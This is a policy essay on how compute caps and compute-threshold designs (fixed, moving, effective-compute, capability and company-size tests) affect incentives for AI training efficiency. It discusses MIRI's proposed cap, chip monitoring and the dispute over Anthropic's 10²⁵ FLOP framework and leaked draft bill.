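Energy has the longest record of how prices and rules affect efficiency. In 1932, the economist John Hicks suggested that when an input becomes more expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999) tested this idea on air conditioners and other household appliances in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*. They tracked how the combinations of price, energy use and other features that manufacturers could offer changed over time.

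Energy prices and regulations didn't affect the overall rate of innovation in the products studied. Higher prices did steer innovation towards saving energy for some products, but not for others. Prices also changed which of the technically possible models manufacturers sold. The AI equivalent of this last effect would be a developer responding to expensive compute by adopting an efficient design that someone else has already published.

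Newell and colleagues also found that manufacturers responded more strongly to energy prices after the government required efficiency labels. Minimum standards significantly raised the products' average efficiency. Even so, a sizeable part of the improvement was unrelated to prices or rules.

Labels probably matter less for AI than for appliances. The buyer of an air conditioner pays for the electricity, so the manufacturer gains from saving energy only if buyers notice. An AI developer pays for its own training compute, so it benefits directly from using less. A minimum efficiency standard would also be difficult to apply to AI, because it limits how much energy an appliance may use to do a given job. A compute cap limits operations regardless of what the model can do, so it can prohibit an efficient large model while allowing an inefficient small one.

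### How much research could continue under a cap

Scarcity can encourage better methods only if researchers still have enough compute to find them. Barnett examined how much compute researchers have needed in the past. He catalogued 36 innovations in the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those the two models inherited from earlier versions. For each, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

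He then asked how many of the 36 innovations would have fitted under different limits. One kind of cap restricts the total operations a researcher or company may perform in a given period, and another restricts the speed of the hardware it may own. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s, which cost about $240,000 at Bornstein and Bedi's price of $30,000 each.

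Some important ideas took little compute to develop. Barnett estimates that all the models in the paper that introduced the Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would now cost between $40 and $120 at the prices used earlier. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which their inventors could test without training a whole model. These could still need many chips. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's data across chips, used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s, so a limit of eight H100s would have blocked it, but a cap on operations would not.

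Counting every innovation equally could make the caps look more restrictive than they would have been, because half of the innovations need not account for half of the progress. The Transformer, which accounted for much of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, fits easily under both caps.

Barnett's method also leaves out failed experiments. If the inventors of the Transformer used 100 times as much compute on unpublished trials, their work would have exceeded the GPT-2 cap. The estimates also omit most later work to check that a method still helps in large models. In experiments with small language models by Sanderson and colleagues, techniques that help at every scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Techniques meant for large models made the smallest ones worse, so a researcher limited to eight chips might wrongly reject them.

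Adaptation works in the other direction. The researchers in Barnett's catalogue had no cap, and they could have run smaller experiments or stopped unpromising ones earlier. Barnett thinks strong caps might also shift research towards methods that take little compute to develop and that suit small training runs. That would be induced innovation, but he can't test this with his data because they show only what a cap would have permitted.

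Caps may become more restrictive over time. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, that number grew 2.5-fold a year. If this growth continued, the typical one would need about 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware as fast as about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Barnett covered only pre-training and only models whose developers publish their methods, so the largest companies' needs could be quite different.

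### Why one proposed cap also restricts research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, wants to prevent anyone from building dangerously capable AI. Its proposed international agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. It would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms, because efficiency gains would undermine the compute limit.

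A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would fit under the cap once methods became 100 times as efficient. That would take a little over four years if compute needs fell threefold a year, two years at Epoch AI's guess of tenfold a year, and about ten years at the 1.57-fold rate from the Dwarkesh Podcast experiments. Any extra research the cap encouraged would shorten these times.

Smaller runs are also harder to police. Under the agreement Koopmanschap and Barten describe, governments would gather AI chips in monitored facilities, admit inspectors, and switch off any hardware whose use they couldn't verify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work for chips that governments know about, and they think governments could track new chips because only a few companies can make them. The weak point is finding hidden chips.

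Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month. If training methods became 100 times more efficient, a hidden site of that size could, in the same time, train the equivalent of a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips have no known corporate owner, far more than the 1,000 such a site would need.

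Limits on chips alone can't stop efficiency research, since about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue would have been possible with eight H100s. MIRI's proposal therefore includes monitoring where AI researchers work and protecting whistleblowers. Barnett accepts that slowing algorithmic progress would delay the benefits of AI as well as its dangers, but thinks some slowing is probably worth it.

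## How the design of a rule changes the incentive

Governments that impose duties on developers without capping compute still have to decide which developers those duties cover. One way is to set a compute threshold, which, unlike most of the alternatives, rewards a company for using fewer operations.

Suppose a company needs 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a fixed capability target with its current method. Its researchers find a method that needs only half as much, 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which saves about $8 million at the low price used earlier. The company has no larger model, earns $600 million a year from AI and spends $200 million a year on AI research and development. Compliance costs $1 million per model.

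| Design | Test in this example | Old method | New method | What the rule adds to the $8 million saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered | Not covered | $1 million |
| Threshold raised with the frontier | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP after a year | Not covered | Not covered | Nothing |
| Threshold lowered as methods improve | 10²⁵ FLOP, then 5 × 10²⁴ after a review | Covered | Not covered until the review | $1 million for a model trained before the review, then nothing |
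| Effective-compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP, measured by the old method | Covered | Covered | Nothing |
| Capability test | A score that this model exceeds | Covered | Covered | Nothing |
| Revenue or research-spending test | $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Covered | Covered | Nothing |
| Combination | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, and large by the revenue or spending test | Covered | Not covered | $1 million |

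### Thresholds that move

If regulators raised the threshold fivefold a year, in step with the largest training runs, it would pass 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three and a half months, and the company could then use its old method without being subject to the rule. If a company's compute needs also grew fivefold a year, the new method would take it from 60% above the threshold to 20% below and keep it there. Under a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the same company would exceed the threshold again after about seven weeks, even with the new method.

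A threshold tied to the largest training run gives the leading developer no reward for using less compute. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, a leader that halves its compute and still has the largest run also halves the threshold, so its run remains ten times the threshold.

Raising the threshold also exempts more capable models, as Ball objected in Hyperdimensional. If training methods become three times as efficient each year and the threshold rises fivefold, the effective compute a developer can use without any duties grows 15-fold a year. Under a fixed threshold, it grows threefold. Regulators would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year to keep this compute constant.

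### The ratchet problem

Cutting the threshold in this way reduces how much a company saves by using a better method. Suppose the company in the example retrains its model every year for four years, and nobody finds a further improvement. Under a fixed threshold, it avoids $4 million in compliance costs. If regulators notice the new method and halve the threshold at the first annual review, it avoids only $1 million.

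Economists call this the ratchet problem, and Soviet factories are the standard example. A manager who beat the production quota could expect a higher quota the next year, so managers learned to hold back. AI developers have much less reason to hold back because they keep their savings on compute. The new method saves $32 million on compute over the four years with or without the ratchet. The ratchet lowers the total reward from $36 million to $33 million.

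How much it weakens the incentive depends on whether a company's own discovery moves the threshold. Let C₀ be the compute a developer would need with some reference method, A its actual efficiency, and F the efficiency that regulators assume for the whole field. The developer needs C₀/A operations, and regulators set the threshold at T/F. The rule therefore covers the developer if:

C₀ > T × A/F

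If F is an average over many developers, one company's discovery barely changes it, and the company can stay below the threshold by staying ahead of the field. If regulators base F on the best known method, A and F rise together for the company that invented it. That company has a reason to keep its method secret, because regulators can't respond to a method they haven't heard of. A ratchet could therefore slow the spread of better methods even if it had little effect on their discovery.

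A developer that hasn't adopted the new method is under the opposite pressure. If it trains with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it owes nothing until the threshold drops to 5 × 10²⁴, and then it owes $1 million for a run of the same size. That gives it a stronger reason to adopt the method, but a small firm may not have the staff to do so.

The European Commission has so far moved a compute threshold only upwards, but developers still can't assume that today's thresholds will last as long as a research project. Anthropic wants a US government agency to review the criteria for coverage at least once a year. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would give rule-making power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Zvi's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* describes an early analysis that called the bill awful because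 the regulator could move the thresholds.

### Effective-compute and capability tests

Under an effective-compute threshold, the company in the example halves its operations but doubles its efficiency, so its total stays at 1.6 × 10²⁵. Switching methods would not help it under a capability test either, because both methods produce an equally good model.

Either design can make a better method slightly less attractive. Suppose another developer has a fixed budget of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses the new method to train a better model. Its effective compute rises from 8 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵, so an effective-compute rule now covers it. A plain compute threshold would not, because the developer performs no more operations than before. The effective-compute rule therefore makes the discovery worth $1 million less to this developer.

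To apply an effective-compute threshold, regulators would need a figure for the efficiency of each developer's method, and researchers don't agree on one even for the whole field. Ho and colleagues' central estimates of threefold and sixfold a year compound to 9-fold and 36-fold over two years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then count as either 9 × 10²⁴ or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when measured against the methods of two years ago, on opposite sides of a 10²⁵ threshold. The figure would also depend on the reference method, since some innovations save more compute in larger runs, and on the kind of data. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an article from the law firm Cravath, points out that models trained on images and audio as well as text can need more calculations, so a reference based on text alone might not suit them.

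The developer is in the best position to measure its own efficiency, by training small models with and without its innovations. But it would benefit from a low result, and regulators could check the result only by learning about methods the developer wants to keep secret.

A capability test comes closer to measuring the danger, but the score depends on how the testers run it. A model may do better with clearer instructions, software tools or more time to reason, so regulators would have to specify how much computation it may use for each answer. The developer also gets the final score only after paying for the training run, although smaller models can help predict it. A developer could also lower the score without saving any compute, for instance by leaving biology papers out of the training data of a model meant for programming.

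Much of what these tests would require doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for a federal law for giving far more detail on the parts that could take effect quickly, above all overriding state laws, than on the measurement methods, the threshold definitions or the institutions that would assess models. Anthropic concedes that there is no mature system of independent evaluators.

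### Rules based on the size of the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan later proposed a different trigger. They argue for regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, identified by something like $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. In their view, many risks depend on a company's overall behavior, such as how well it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally before release. They also think that a threshold based on one model's training compute becomes outdated quickly, especially as developers gain more from computation when a model is used. Under their proposal, smaller companies could train models without worrying about the rules.

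A spending test barely rewards a company for using fewer operations. The company in the example would reduce its research spending from $200 million to $192 million, and many companies would spend the $8 million on other research. The saving could matter to a company just above $1 billion, but so could cheaper chips or a smaller research staff. Such a company might even cut its work on efficiency, because a spending test counts the cost of exploratory research, which the Commission leaves out of its compute count.

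Heim and Koessler argue that compute is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it cheaply before training starts. They see a threshold as a first filter that selects models for closer examination, and would leave decisions about safeguards to later evaluations. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, of which 50 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. At the roughly €0.6 million per model that The Future Society's figures imply, evaluating all 1,000 would cost €600 million, compared with €30 million for only the 50.

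Revenue is a poor early test of which developers to regulate because a company can train a dangerous model before it has earned anything. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that added a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this would have let a well-funded laboratory with no revenue train frontier models "while owing nothing". Zvi found a similar gap in another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which counts the revenue a model has already earned, so a new model would start out exempt. A threshold based on research spending would cover a well-funded laboratory sooner.

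Supporters of compute thresholds and supporters of company-size tests both say their approach spares small developers. Supporters of compute thresholds point to the cost of a large run, but a fixed threshold protects small developers less as computing gets cheaper. If the price of an operation keeps falling at the same rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP that costs $10 million today would cost about $2.2 million in five years. A company-size test protects small firms for longer, but it also exempts a small firm that trains a dangerous model.

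Combining the tests can reduce this problem. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes three tiers in the FRONTIER Act:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations owes transparency and incident reports.
- Developers with $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months also need a published safety framework and an annual independent audit.
- Developers with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also retain a licensed organisation for continuing assessment. The post expects this tier to contain about five companies.

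If the upper tiers apply only to developers with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, the largest companies would save the most by staying below that threshold. They are also the least likely to do so, because they compete to have the best model.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts the high thresholds common in US bills with the EU's combination of a lower threshold and the power to designate models below it. If the company in the example still had a 20% chance of being designated, dropping below 10²⁵ FLOP would save it an expected $800,000 instead of $1 million.

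### The dispute over 10²⁵ FLOP

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 also combines the tests. It would cover only developers that have models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and count as large by the revenue and spending figures in the table. These companies would have to publish a report on their models' risks at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator.

According to the framework, the revenue and spending tests are meant to "capture very large developers", and the scope reflects Anthropic's current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires. The framework also says that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a capability threshold might then make sense. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the broader reasons for regulation: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated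 AI research that could make the other three worse.

In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, describing the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the compute threshold. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10²⁵ FLOP was still the frontier. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

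The argument resumed on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive called for federal legislation. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles, including risk assessments, embedded evaluators and "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports Sacks's reply that the threshold was about a hundredth of the compute of leading models, and that smaller firms would find the costs harder to absorb than well-funded laboratories would.

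The June framework offers the strongest answer to Sacks because it would exempt a start-up that earns less than $500 million from AI and spends less than $1 billion on research, however much compute it used. If the bill keeps both conditions, it could cover start-ups that become very successful, but not most small ones. His objection would be much stronger against a bill with only the compute threshold. It also has some force if regulators define AI revenue broadly, since an established software company could then pass $500 million by adding AI features to its existing products.

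Cimino's statement answered four criticisms of the bill, which concerned overriding state laws, the power to block a model, how much harm counts as catastrophic, and whether the draft took account of that summer's AI incidents. None concerned the compute threshold. Many critics thought the bill was too weak. Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad", as quoted in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

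Sacks compares the threshold with the largest current models, which would justify raising it as the frontier advances, whereas Anthropic compares it with the compute that a dangerous model might need, which would justify lowering it as methods improve. If methods have improved threefold a year since President Biden's order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, the equivalent threshold by June 2026 was about 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so Anthropic's figure is somewhat more lenient. At the annual rate of 1.57-fold from the Dwarkesh Podcast experiments, the equivalent was about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Anthropic's figure is stricter.

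### What Anthropic's proposal would do to efficiency

Because the proposal also sets a condition on company size, it would give most developers no new reason to save compute. A small firm would be exempt whether it used 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ FLOP. A leading laboratory that used 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model could halve its compute and still use 50 times the threshold amount.

The incentive would remain for large companies whose biggest model is slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP, like the one in the example, but there would be few of them. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 2.6 new models a year in the range that a $1 million compliance cost would affect. If a quarter of these were the largest model of a company that met the size test, the proposal would affect fewer than one model a year.

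For those few companies, the incentive could be substantial. Anthropic's proposal also includes a security programme and regular attempts to break into the developer's own systems. If all the duties cost $10 million, the rule would raise the new method's value to the company in the example from $8 million to $18 million. A large AI company would want much of the security work anyway, so the rule would probably add less than that.

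A start-up approaching $500 million in AI revenue could also gain from a more efficient training method. If it got its largest model below 10²⁵ FLOP before then, it could pass the revenue threshold without taking on the duties. It would also have to keep its later models below 10²⁵ FLOP, which would be difficult if it wanted to compete with the leading laboratories.

Anthropic's draft could also remove an existing incentive. Under California's SB 53, even a small laboratory with no revenue can avoid some duties by finding a method that cuts the training compute for its largest model from 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to below 10²⁶. Nathan Calvin, another critic quoted by Zvi, says the draft would override laws such as SB 53. If it did, and kept the framework's size test, that laboratory would have no duties whether or not it used the more efficient method, which would save it only the cost of the compute.
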